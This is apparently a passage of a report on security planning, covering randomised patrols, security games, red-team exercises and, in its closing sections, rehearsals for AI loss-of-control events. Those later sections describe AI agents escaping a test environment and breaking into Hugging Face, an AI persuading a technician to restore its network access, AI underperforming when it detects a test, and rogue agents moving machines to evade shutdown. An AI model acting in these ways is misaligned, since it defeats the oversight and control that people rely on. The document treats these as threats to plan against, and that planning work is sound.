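Governments often handle this problem by writing a public version and a secret one. Britain publishes a National Risk Register and keeps the underlying assessment classified, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) says the public still lacks a full picture of hostile activity by Russia, China and Iran, and tells the government to "stop being squeamish". People can prepare for cyberattacks or damage to undersea cables without knowing how the authorities would detect them.

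The managers of the riverside water plant could divide their plan in the same way, publishing that it exists, what it can achieve and who is in charge. A saboteur who wants a long outage may lose interest if he knows that they can restore the supply within a day. Residents need to know who can order an evacuation, partly so that they don't obey an impostor. Publication also lets outsiders question whether one day is realistic. If restoring the supply would really take three weeks, the decision is harder, and it may be reasonable to withhold the details for a short time while the managers buy more pumps. The Cygnus case is a warning against withholding them for years.

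Thresholds, locations and timing are more likely to need protection. The saboteur can use the gauge reading that triggers a shutdown, the location of the spare pumps' shed and the hour when the guards change to decide where or when to act, and residents rarely need to know these details. The managers can't take them back once they are online, where AI systems as well as people may read them.

Both lists have exceptions. Residents must know at what river level to leave and where to assemble. Publishing the date of a pandemic exercise is harmless, but publishing the date of an exercise that will take every police officer out of the city centre may not be. The managers should publish which office can order a shutdown, but not the office-holder's private telephone number.

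Some people outside the plant still need the protected details. Fire crews have to know where the pumps are, and an independent inspector should check whether the shutdown threshold makes sense. The American chemical law gave responders and researchers more information than it gave the public. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the managers should consider what would happen if the saboteur had the whole plan. If he could shut down the plant by tampering with one gauge, they should install a second one rather than rely on his not knowing the threshold.

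## How can defenders avoid being exploited through predictable responses?

An attacker may not need the written plan if he can watch people carry it out. If a patrol passes the same door at ten past every hour, he can learn the gap between visits in a few evenings, even if the rota is locked away. A defender can make a routine harder to learn by randomizing part of it. This works well for patrols but less well in an emergency, when many people have to act together.

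### One patrol and two terminals

Suppose an airport has two terminals and only one patrol. A successful attack is worth 5 to the attacker at terminal 1 and 3 at terminal 2, and the airport loses the same amount. He gains nothing if he attacks the patrolled terminal. If the patrol always guards terminal 1, he attacks terminal 2 and the airport loses 3.

Now suppose the police choose at random each morning and guard terminal 1 with probability p. On average, the attacker gains:

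Terminal 1: 5 × (1 − p)

Terminal 2: 3 × p

Raising p, the probability that the police patrol terminal 1, protects that terminal but leaves terminal 2 more exposed. The attacker will pick whichever terminal offers the higher expected gain, so the police do best by making the two gains equal. At p = 0.625, his expected gain is 1.875 at either terminal. Knowing p doesn't help him do better, as long as he doesn't know where the patrol is that day.

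| Patrol | What the attacker knows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at terminal 1 | Where the patrol is | 3 |
| Fixed rota, five days in eight at terminal 1 | The rota | 5 |
| Random, even odds | The odds | 2.5 |
| Random, 0.625 at terminal 1 | The odds | 1.875 |
| Random, 0.625 at terminal 1 | The odds and the day's draw | 3.75 |

The fixed rota divides the patrol's time in the right proportions but gives the worst result in the table, because the attacker can wait for a day when the patrol is at terminal 2 and attack terminal 1. A leaked draw is also worse than a patrol that never moves. An attacker who knows the draw gains 3 with probability 0.625 and 5 with probability 0.375 if he must attack on a particular day, and 5 if he can wait. The police should therefore make the draw as late as they can and tell few people the result.

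### Security games in practice

Until 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport set up one vehicle checkpoint a day on the roads leading in. They left it in place all day and rotated through the roads in a fixed order. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) points out that an attacker could have predicted which road the police would check on any date.

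*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes ARMOR, a program researchers built because the police wanted a random schedule. Airport safety experts estimate how much an attacker would gain and the police would lose from an attack on each target. The program allows for several kinds of attacker, such as serious terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, and gives each a probability. It assumes that each kind will watch the police, learn the odds that they will be at each target, and then choose its best target. It finds the odds that leave the police best off on average and uses them to draw a schedule. Officers can override the schedule, and ARMOR warns them if a change might weaken it.

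ARMOR began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols in the terminals that November. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), this was probably the first use of game theory to recommend day-to-day security operations, and the airport police kept the system for another ten years. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on American flights, adopted a similar system in 2009. Scheduling marshals was harder because each marshal's flights had to form a round trip. The US Coast Guard used another system to plan patrol boat escorts for ferries in New York, Boston and Houston.

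Researchers call sequential games of this kind Stackelberg security games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) questions whether a sequential model always fits, since some attackers may not watch long enough to learn the odds. In the two-terminal example, 0.625 is the safest choice whether or not the attacker has been watching, because the airport loses exactly what he gains. When the two sides value the targets differently, the best odds can depend on what he has seen.

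The odds also depend on the experts' estimates. If an attack on terminal 2 is really worth 5 to the attacker and the airport would lose 5, the airport's expected loss is 3.125 when the patrol uses the 0.625 rule, compared with 2.5 when it tosses a coin. Taylor and colleagues tested ARMOR by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. That is reassuring about this kind of error, but they acknowledge that other errors in the estimates could change the schedule a great deal.

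### What the evaluations measured

In calculations for the Los Angeles dog patrols, three teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. However, the calculations used the same model of the attacker that had produced the schedule. In a laboratory game, volunteers earned money by raiding pirates' treasure, whose defences represented the airport's. ARMOR's schedules did better than choosing with equal probability whether the volunteers could see the defender's strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. The game is better evidence because real people, though not terrorists, made the attacker's choices.

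Records from the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including more than 20 guns in one car. Perrault and colleagues say the police seized many more guns and drugs after the airport began using ARMOR. But the airport's security budget had also grown, and Taylor and colleagues note that the police went from one checkpoint a day to several. More searches would probably have found more guns even on a fixed schedule, and most people with a gun in the car are not planning to attack an airport.

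The Coast Guard reported finding more illegal activity in port without adding patrols, and its evaluation found that the patrols had become less predictable. Neither result shows whether the patrols prevented an attack.

The most careful field test took place on the Los Angeles Metro, where passengers without tickets are common enough to count. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes it as the largest field evaluation of a security game by length and number of officers. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) compared two kinds of random schedule over 21 weekdays. Officers caught 15.5 people per half hour with schedules from a security game and 9.6 with schedules that gave every option the same probability.

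Officers checked 97 passengers per half hour with the game-theoretic schedule and 61 with the other. Either way, they caught about 16 per cent of the passengers they checked. The game-theoretic schedule's advantage therefore came almost entirely from sending officers where there were more passengers. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that officers who always went to the busiest stations might have done as well over such a short period. They had no time to test that and suggest a trial of perhaps a year to see how passengers adapt.

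No evaluation of these systems measures how many attacks they prevented. Terrorist attacks are too rare for a simple count to show much, and Taylor and colleagues say that switching a system on and off to test it would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. They also had no way to count attackers who stayed away. Data can be lacking even for a large programme such as the air marshals. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport security, had reviewed the marshals' scheduling system and found it useful, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had no data on how effective the marshals themselves were. The auditors told the TSA to look for ways to measure deterrence, starting with the marshals.

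### Trials of predictability itself

Two randomised trials with ordinary offenders come closer to testing whether unpredictability helps. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with police in Rajasthan, India, on a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011. Some police stations always set up their checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others moved it at random among their three best roads, and a third group ran no campaign.

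Night accidents fell by 35 per cent in the areas with moving checkpoints, and night deaths by 36 per cent, though the estimate for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. (The paper's abstract lists falls of 17 and 25 per cent for moving checkpoints, but its main text gives those figures as the averages for both kinds.) Police at fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked, which suggests drivers had learned to take another road.

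Some results don't fit that explanation. After the campaign, police checked the second-best road in every area. In areas where they had checked only the best road during the campaign, they found about a third fewer drunk drivers on the second-best road than in areas with no campaign. Drivers who had seen one checkpoint may have assumed there were others.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied market stalls in Chile during a September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at ten, and others at unpredictable times. Surveyors posing as shoppers then tried to buy the fish. Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, while predictable ones cut it by 6, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some sellers hid the fish in coolers, and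 others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban.

Both trials support the idea that people exploit a fixed routine once they learn it. How quickly they learn it also affects which strategy works best. In simulations based on the Indian data, Banerjee and colleagues found that if drivers had correctly understood the police's strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days and put 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the favourite road. Because the drivers actually had little idea what to expect, a campaign of about 100 days was better, since it was long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. A terrorist planning one attack may have far fewer chances to learn than a driver who goes out drinking every week, but he can also spend months watching a single building.

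### When responders have to follow a routine

Airport police can change a checkpoint's location every morning because each team can do the same job anywhere. But after an explosion, fire crews, ambulances and police have to meet, agree who is in charge and leave a road clear for the injured. They can do this quickly because they have practised it, but an attacker can use that routine to predict where they will be.

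Several groups have set off one bomb and timed a second for the people who came to help. Before its attack at Warrenpoint in Northern Ireland in August 1979, the IRA had watched how the British Army behaved after earlier bombings. It bombed an army convoy and then the nearby gatehouse where soldiers had set up a command post. The second bomb killed more people than the first.

A response can also fail because the attacker sees it happening. When Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics in September 1972, armed police in tracksuits climbed onto the roof of the building. Television crews filmed them live, and the athletes' rooms had television sets. The police abandoned the attempt once they realised that the gunmen could be watching. They needed to keep cameras away or cut off the broadcast. A less predictable plan would not have solved this problem, just as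 randomising an airport's security schedule doesn't help if the day's schedule leaks.

Emergencies also disrupt any schedule that depends on exact timing. On the Los Angeles Metro, the first random patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then couldn't rejoin the plan. The researchers replaced the schedules with a phone application that gave officers new actions from wherever they were. In the 21-day trial, delays averaged 12 minutes, and the officers could carry on afterwards. Similarly, a fire crew with three possible routes needs a way to continue without waiting for instructions if one is blocked.

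### Provocation and false alarms

Sometimes an attacker wants defenders to follow their own response plan. A group too weak to win a fight may attack in the hope that the government will arrest or bomb people who had no part in it, driving them to the group's side. In a video released in 2004, Osama bin Laden boasted that al-Qaeda could make American generals rush somewhere remote, at great expense, just by sending two fighters there with a banner. He had reason to exaggerate his control over events, but the tactic works as long as the response costs the government more than the provocation cost him.

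Random responses are a poor answer to provocation. Suppose a caller loses 1 by making a hoax bomb threat and gains 10 if it closes the airport for a day. If managers close the airport after every threat, he comes out 9 ahead. If they toss a coin, he still comes out 4 ahead on average, and they ignore half of the real warnings. But if police can check the threat first and mistake only one hoax in twenty for a real bomb, he ends up 0.5 behind on average and has no reason to call, unless he finds a way to make his hoaxes more convincing.

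A smaller response can also remove an adversary's incentive to provoke it. If managers can clear and search one hall while the rest of the airport stays open, a hoax that fools them achieves much less. A government's equivalent might be to arrest the people who carried out an attack instead of everyone in their district. It would have to accept looking weak for a time, which may be politically harder than designing the plan.

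An attacker can also use false alarms to wear responders down. Suppose one of every ten alarms from a plant's perimeter fence is a real intruder. If a saboteur shakes the fence to add 90 false alarms for every ten, only one in a hundred is real, and the guards will probably stop running to respond. Wind also sets off false alarms, but a saboteur does it deliberately to slow the guards before a break-in.

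Each alarm lets an attacker see which gate the guards use, how long they take and whether anyone stays behind. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model of the Chilean markets, stallholders similarly learn more from every inspection about what inspectors overlook. Frequent inspections did cut illegal sales by less than infrequent ones, 7 points against 16, but the difference could easily be chance. Outsiders who can see a defender's drills can learn from them in the same way.

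### What the remedies cost

Planners can rehearse several responses instead of one and choose among them on the day. A city that divides 12 drills a year among three plans practises each plan only four times. The services also have to choose the same plan. If the fire and ambulance services each picked one at random, they would match only a third of the time. One person therefore has to choose for everyone and tell them over a channel that the attacker can't intercept, and the response may stall if that person is out of reach.

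Varying only the staging point, where crews gather before going in, takes fewer resources than varying the whole plan. Suppose there are three staging points, two, five and eight minutes from the scene. If crews choose one at random with equal odds, an attacker who has prepared for one point will find them there a third of the time. But the average journey rises to five minutes, from two if they always used the nearest point, and that delay could lead to deaths if there is no second explosion to avoid. Crews can reduce the danger at any staging point by searching it before they gather, though that also takes time.

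Checking a report before sending crews works against hoaxes and some decoys, but it delays the response to every real emergency. Crews can shorten the delay by putting on their equipment and starting their engines while someone checks the report. The check has to use a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a second river gauge or a guard who can see the fence. Automatic cut-offs, including those proposed for AI systems, avoid the delay but make the response easier to predict.

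Reserves help even if the defender guesses wrongly about what the attacker will do next. If a city has 12 ambulances and keeps four back, it can still send some to a second attack elsewhere, but the first casualties have only eight. An attacker may also try to draw out the reserve with a false alarm, so the dispatcher needs a rule about how much evidence to require before sending it.

Commanders with discretion can respond to things the plan left out, such as a suspicious van beside the staging point. They can also choose not to react to a provocation when a rule would have closed the airport. But people are bad at choosing at random, and a commander who relies on instinct may develop habits as easy to learn as a written rule. Other services may also not know what she will do. In the Los Angeles trial, officers chose to depart from the equal-odds schedules eight times and never from the game's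 schedules. This may mean people will follow a random plan if it makes sense to them. Commanders could therefore let a program choose the location and keep the right to overrule it.

Verification and reserves seem the best places to start, because both still help when the attacker knows about them. Varying locations is worthwhile if crews can reach the alternatives nearly as fast. The chain of command, radio procedures and medical treatment should usually stay the same, since responders depend on them heavily and an attacker gains less from knowing them.

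Most of this variation is wasted against a storm. Suppose a storm is equally likely to flood either airport terminal, and a pump crew can prevent the damage wherever it is stationed. Keeping the crew at terminal 1 gives an average loss of 1.5. Moving it at random with the 0.625 rule gives 1.875, because those odds produce the same expected loss whichever terminal floods. The unpredictability would increase the airport's expected loss without affecting the storm, and the crew would get less practice at each terminal. Reserves are still useful if a second storm follows, and a second staging point helps if the first is under water, but planners should choose between staging points based on road conditions rather than at random.

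A city could keep one well-practised routine for natural disasters and accidents and use varied plans for attacks. An attacker would then benefit from making a bomb look like a gas leak, so crews should treat any unexplained explosion as a possible attack until they know the cause. They can safely use the single routine for a hurricane because nobody can fake one.

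## What can red teams reveal, and what do they miss?

Defenders can look for their own habits and blind spots before an attacker finds them. Many organisations give this job to a red team, a group assigned to think or act as the adversary to find weaknesses in a plan. The term covers several different activities, and a plan that survives one may fail another.

### Four ways to test a plan

The cheapest kind of red teaming is a critical review. The managers of the riverside water plant could ask someone who didn't write the flood plan to read it as a saboteur would. She might notice that the shutdown depends on a single river gauge. A reviewer can read a whole plan in a few days, but she finds only faults that are visible on paper, and nobody plays out a response to the attacks she suggests.

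In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency. Often an organiser just reads out events, such as the river reaching five metres, and the staff say what they would do. An opposing player makes the exercise harder by responding to the managers' decisions. If they send someone to check the gauge by eye, he may block the road. The exercise could reveal that two managers each think the other has to order the shutdown, but it can't show whether the spare pumps would start.

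A covert test shows what staff do when they don't know they are being tested. For example, a tester in a contractor's jacket might try to walk into the pump hall. The tester usually tries only one step of an attack and stops once inside. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach a target while the guards try to stop it. This tests the whole response, but the guards have to know about it beforehand so that nobody uses live ammunition.

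### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran a $250 million war game with about 13,500 troops and a network of 42 computer simulations. It wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination. The scenario was set in 2007. The Blue side played an American force, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red side as a rogue commander in the Middle East.

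Van Riper wrote in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that he sent his most sensitive orders by courier because he knew Blue could intercept electronic messages. His airfields used flashing lights instead of radio. After Blue gave him an ultimatum and ignored two offers of talks, he decided an attack was coming and struck first. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtained his report, says his forces defeated the simulated naval group in ten minutes, with some of them firing from commercial ships.

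A retired naval officer who assessed the damage counted major warships and amphibious ships among Blue's losses. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of either type. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

The controllers also barred Red from starting a significant attack at night and refused Van Riper's requests to shoot down transport aircraft and use chemical weapons. On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers then arranged for Red's air defences to switch off if Blue's strikes missed them, and had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands. When Blue couldn't find the Red commander, the controllers gave Blue his location every day until his scheduled death. Van Riper concluded that after 29 July Blue no longer faced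 an enemy who could win.

General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered him at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but said that the real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the computers had moved the simulated ships to match. This put the simulated ships within sight of the shore, instead of over the horizon where their defences would have worked. Operators had also turned off some of those defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

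Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when Blue would have to do certain things. If so, part of Red's success came from exploiting the exercise's timetable rather than a flaw in the concept. Kernan had the transport planes for only 36 hours, so he couldn't wait for chemicals to clear from a landing site, as a real commander would have. Van Riper recorded two other explanations for the ban on chemical weapons: the weapons did not suit the character he was playing, and Blue's response would have been too highly classified for the exercise. The controllers may have had several good reasons for the ban, but Van Riper had no fixed rule to plan around.

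Restarting the game was reasonable, because ending it after ten minutes would have wasted the troops' time and a fleet can learn from a second attempt. The scripting weakened the evidence more, because no one could tell afterwards whether Blue's ideas would have beaten an opponent who was free to respond. The later stages could still show whether commanders could share information, which was one of the things Kernan wanted to know.

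The organisers did learn from the surprise attack. Major General Cash, who directed the experiment, said at the same briefing that an intelligence tool meant to warn Blue had "obviously" failed, because Blue's staff did not foresee the strike. Their commander had suspected it, though. Kernan recommended only two of the four main concepts for adoption and held the intelligence tool back for more work.

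### Covert tests at American airports

In 2015 undercover auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to carry weapons and mock explosives past airport screeners. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. Even allowing for chance, the true failure rate for attempts like these was probably at least 88 per cent, if the tests were independent.

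John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, which employs the screeners, had responded to results of this kind at a House hearing. He said testers know the screening procedures exactly and can hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could, as ABC News recounts. But in testimony quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, the inspector general, John Roth, said his auditors had no special knowledge or training. If Roth was right, an ordinary attacker might have done about as well as his auditors.

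In a report completed that September, Roth's office blamed the failures in its tests on the technology, the procedures and human error. The report covered eight airports, according to The Washington Times. Roth said the results were consistent at every airport, so it is unlikely that a few careless teams were responsible, and an attacker would have gained little by choosing one airport over another.

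The tests measured how often a hidden item gets through a checkpoint, which is only part of the vulnerability term in the risk formula. A terrorist would also have to obtain a working bomb and set it off. He may not know how often screeners miss things, and may not try if he believes they find nearly everything.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in advance the attacker that American nuclear plants must be able to defeat. This "design basis threat", whose details are not public, specifies the characteristics of mock attackers and the equipment and tactics they may use. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes it as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. In 2007 the NRC expanded it to include attackers who split into several teams and enter from several points.

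Defining the attacker gives every plant the same standard and lets its owner know when the defences are sufficient. It also limits what a private company has to prepare for, so the definition reflects both a forecast of what terrorists can do and a decision about who should pay for security.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes inspections in which specialists first talk through attacks on a model of the site, then use what they learn to plan commando-style assaults aimed at possible weaknesses. The mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Meanwhile, a separate shift of guards protects the plant. Active-duty special forces advisers help design the attacks and judge how well the mock attackers perform.

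In 2025, the inspectors rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In 2023, they rated 33 of 35 effective. The guards evidently can defeat attackers of the assumed strength most of the time, at least when they know the date. The airport screeners had no such warning, which may be one reason they did so much worse. These exercises can't show how well the guards would respond to an attack they weren't expecting.

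The inspections are now changing. The staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) announced a limit on how many of the defined threat's attributes an attack scenario can combine, using a scoring method the industry is developing. Staff also planned to change how they test some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. In April 2026 the commissioners gave plant owners a larger role in writing the scenarios and told inspectors to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), after the current three-year cycle the NRC will observe one exercise run by the owner instead of running its own.

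Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defends the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argues that owners know their plants best, so their involvement will make the attacks more realistic, and that both sides will learn more if they aren't worrying about who won. The NRC will still choose the target. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has criticised the NRC for years, calls the replacement a "stage-managed event" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*.

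Groom is right that owners have useful knowledge, but the inspectors could get it by asking them. An owner who helps write the attack has an interest in its outcome, because failing the exercise may mean paying for more guards. Removing the labels might make guards more willing to admit mistakes, but it will also make it harder for Congress to notice if plants start to do worse.

### What a red team needs

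Before 2001, plant owners often used their own guards or those of other plants as mock attackers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. A guard may not try hard to embarrass his colleagues. The NRC later required a trained force separate from the plant's guards, although the industry still hired it (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2013). Who pays the red team probably matters less than who can change its plan or its conclusions. In Millennium Challenge, for example, the command that had developed the concepts being tested also decided which of the red team's moves counted.

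No exercise can give the red player complete freedom, since troops have to go home and nobody should get hurt. But organisers can set the limits beforehand and record each later intervention and the reason for it, so that readers can set aside the results it affected. Van Riper did this after the fact in his report, noting beside each restriction how much he thought it weakened the assessment.

How much the red team should know depends on what the defenders want to find out. Giving it the plan shows whether the defence still works after a leak, while giving it only what an outsider could learn shows how a less well-informed attacker might do. Managers who can afford both tests could use two teams and compare the results. If the team with the plan succeeds in eight attempts out of ten and the team without it in three, much of the defence depends on secrecy, and the managers should worry about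 a leak.

After defenders fix the faults, they also need another round of testing in which the red team can change its methods. If a tester hides the same mock bomb in the same place every year, screeners may learn to find only that bomb. Roth testified in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* (2016) that his office had carried out eight covert testing audits of airport screening since 2004. An earlier series of tests on checked luggage had found no noticeable improvement since 2009, even though the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training. Without a later round of tests, the agency could have cited the spending as proof of progress.

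Someone must also have the power to get the faults fixed. Roth told Congress that the 2015 results did not surprise the TSA, because its own covert tests had already produced similar ones (Defense Daily, *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). The agency knew about the problem but had not solved it. By contrast, when NRC inspectors find a deficiency at a nuclear plant, they stay on site until the owner has put temporary protection in place, and then review the permanent repair.

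### What a clean result is worth

A red team that gets in proves there is a way in, but one that fails shows only that its own attempts didn't work. Suppose a site has 40 possible routes in, two of them unguarded, and a red team tries three at random. It will miss both gaps about 85 per cent of the time. A saboteur who spends a month looking for a gap has a much better chance of finding one. The NRC's staff had a similar concern about running only one exercise in each inspection, because it may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. They asked to go back to two, but the commissioners kept it at one.

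More tests help, but even if screeners catch all of 30 hidden items, their true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent. That calculation also assumes that future attackers will use the same methods as the testers, in the same proportions, whereas an adaptive adversary will look for whichever method works best. Planners therefore shouldn't use the share of passed tests in a risk formula as the probability that a defence will hold.

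A red team also tends to share its employer's beliefs about the enemy. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its main communications, because that is what they would have done. They gave up this assumption only after detailed briefings on Van Riper's couriers. At nuclear plants, the shared assumption is written down as the design basis threat. The NRC expects its exercises to prepare a plant for an attack equivalent to that threat, but the exercises can't show what a stronger force would do.

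The defence can change too. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed new security rules that it said would reduce costs while maintaining protection against credible threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on the local police. If a plant's owner did so, its own guards' past victories in mock attacks would help little in predicting the result of a real one. Inspectors would need to find out how quickly the police could arrive.

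A red team's findings are also useful to attackers. The NRC withholds the details of its exercises, and Roth (2015) told Congress that the TSA was justified in classifying his test results. But secrecy can protect officials from criticism. The Pentagon took eleven years to release part of Van Riper's report after the National Security Archive asked for it in 2013. The TSA's acting director lost his job soon after the press revealed the 67 failures. Publishing the overall result but keeping the method secret is often a sensible compromise, though even the result could encourage an attacker who had assumed the screeners were good.

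### Rehearsals for an AI catastrophe

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have begun rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe caused by their own technology. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that the executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. They assume the public would turn against them and Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut AI down. OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

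In some of these scenarios the cause is a swarm of AI agents that has escaped from a company's test environment, and in others it is a person misusing a model. The planning includes red-teaming for worst cases, but Curi writes that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. She mentions no player who plays the AI. The companies may run other exercises that do include one, and they would have little reason to tell a reporter about them. In the exercises she describes, though, the AI has already done its damage, and the opponents who respond to the companies' moves are voters and politicians.

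An exercise that treats the catastrophe as finished is a sensible way to prepare for a political crisis, but it can't show whether the companies could stop the AI. Unlike an earthquake, agents still running on stolen computers might react to the shutdown attempt, for instance by moving to other machines.

Governments have held exercises on AI emergencies too. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times at RAND, in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council during a "robot insurgency". Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had German, Dutch and French officials play cabinet members, as described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, used the second of its two exercises to test a draft guide to sharing information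 about AI incidents (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*). Exercises like these can reveal confusion about who decides and who must tell whom. To find out whether an AI could exploit the participants' decisions, the organisers would need someone to hear those decisions and then choose the AI's next move.

Tests of AI security show why the opponent has to be able to respond. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that machine-learning defences which hold up against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adjust to them.

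### Playing an opponent who may be cleverer

Van Riper was at least as experienced as the commanders he fought, but someone who plays an advanced AI may have to represent an opponent that thinks faster than she does and notices things she would miss. She can't make herself more intelligent, but the organisers can give her other advantages.

The organisers could give the AI's side more time to prepare. Five people could spend a month on it, while the officials get an hour for each decision. The organisers could also give the AI's side more information, such as the full response plan and a seat in the room where the officials are talking. Finally, they could let the person playing the AI take back moves that fail, which crudely imitates an opponent who can foresee which ideas will fail. If each of her ideas has a one in five chance of working, independently of the others, ten tries give her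 an 89 per cent chance of finding one that works.

The organisers can also give the AI an ability without asking anyone to work out how the AI acquired it. They might announce that it has copied itself to computers abroad, or that it can imitate a minister's voice on the telephone, and ask the officials what they would do next. As with the design basis threat, someone has to choose the list of abilities, and the defenders will prepare for whatever is on it. Changing the list between rounds reduces this problem.

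An AI system could play the adversary in a red-team exercise and might find moves that no person would. But it would need access to the plan, and it may perform below its ability if it detects signs that it is being tested.

Some moves are also hard for umpires to judge. When Red's missiles hit a ship in Millennium Challenge, an experienced officer could estimate the damage. But if the player says that the AI talks a technician into restoring its network access, there is little data on how often that would work, so the umpire's opinion may decide the outcome. The umpire could run that stage twice, once with the technician persuaded and once with him refusing. A plan that works only if the technician refuses needs a second safeguard, however likely he is to refuse.

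Defenders learn more from losing such an exercise than from winning it. If people with these advantages can beat a plan, a cleverer AI with the same access probably could too. If the defenders reply, as Pistole did, that no real opponent would know so much, they should say which piece of information made the difference and how they intend to keep it from the AI. If the plan survives, the players may just not have thought of the right attack. Organisers can still compare two plans by setting the same players against both and seeing which takes longer to beat.

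## Does a misaligned AI behave like an adaptive adversary?

Someone who plays an AI in an exercise has to decide whether, when people try to stop it, the AI looks for another way to finish its task or sets out to defeat them. The incidents of 2026 include many examples of the first. Signs that a system foresaw how people would respond are few and weak, though researchers disagree about how much that means.

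### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Under the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, people have lost control when nobody controls what at least one general-purpose AI system is doing, and getting control back would be impossible or extremely costly. An AI system that ignores an instruction but stops when an engineer switches off its server would not meet this definition.

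*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition and divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In accidental loss of control, no system sets out to do so. For example, people may depend on AI until they lose the skills to manage without it, or many systems may interact too fast for anyone to step in.

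Gruetzemacher thinks an accident ends when someone breaks the connections between the systems involved, whereas an adversary adapts to the response. Suppose two trading programs react to each other's sales and drive down a share price. Halting trade ends the loop because neither program has the goal of causing a crash. A program with that goal could start selling on another exchange. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and a planned series of increasingly severe measures for adversaries.

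He acknowledges some overlap, and several of his scenarios are hard to classify. In one that he counts as accidental, AI systems across many kinds of infrastructure reinforce one another's behaviour and seem to act like an adversary, although none of them has a plan. In another, which he counts as adversarial, a swarm of fairly simple agents copy themselves and adapt to avoid removal. In both cases, responders might see activity return soon after they shut it down, and they would have to choose a response before they knew the cause.

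Gruetzemacher counts gradual dependence on AI as accidental, but disconnecting the systems would not bring back skills that people lost years ago. It seems safer for a planner to ask what would happen after a particular intervention than to decide first whether the system is an adversary.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a language model that could use a computer to work on a task. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

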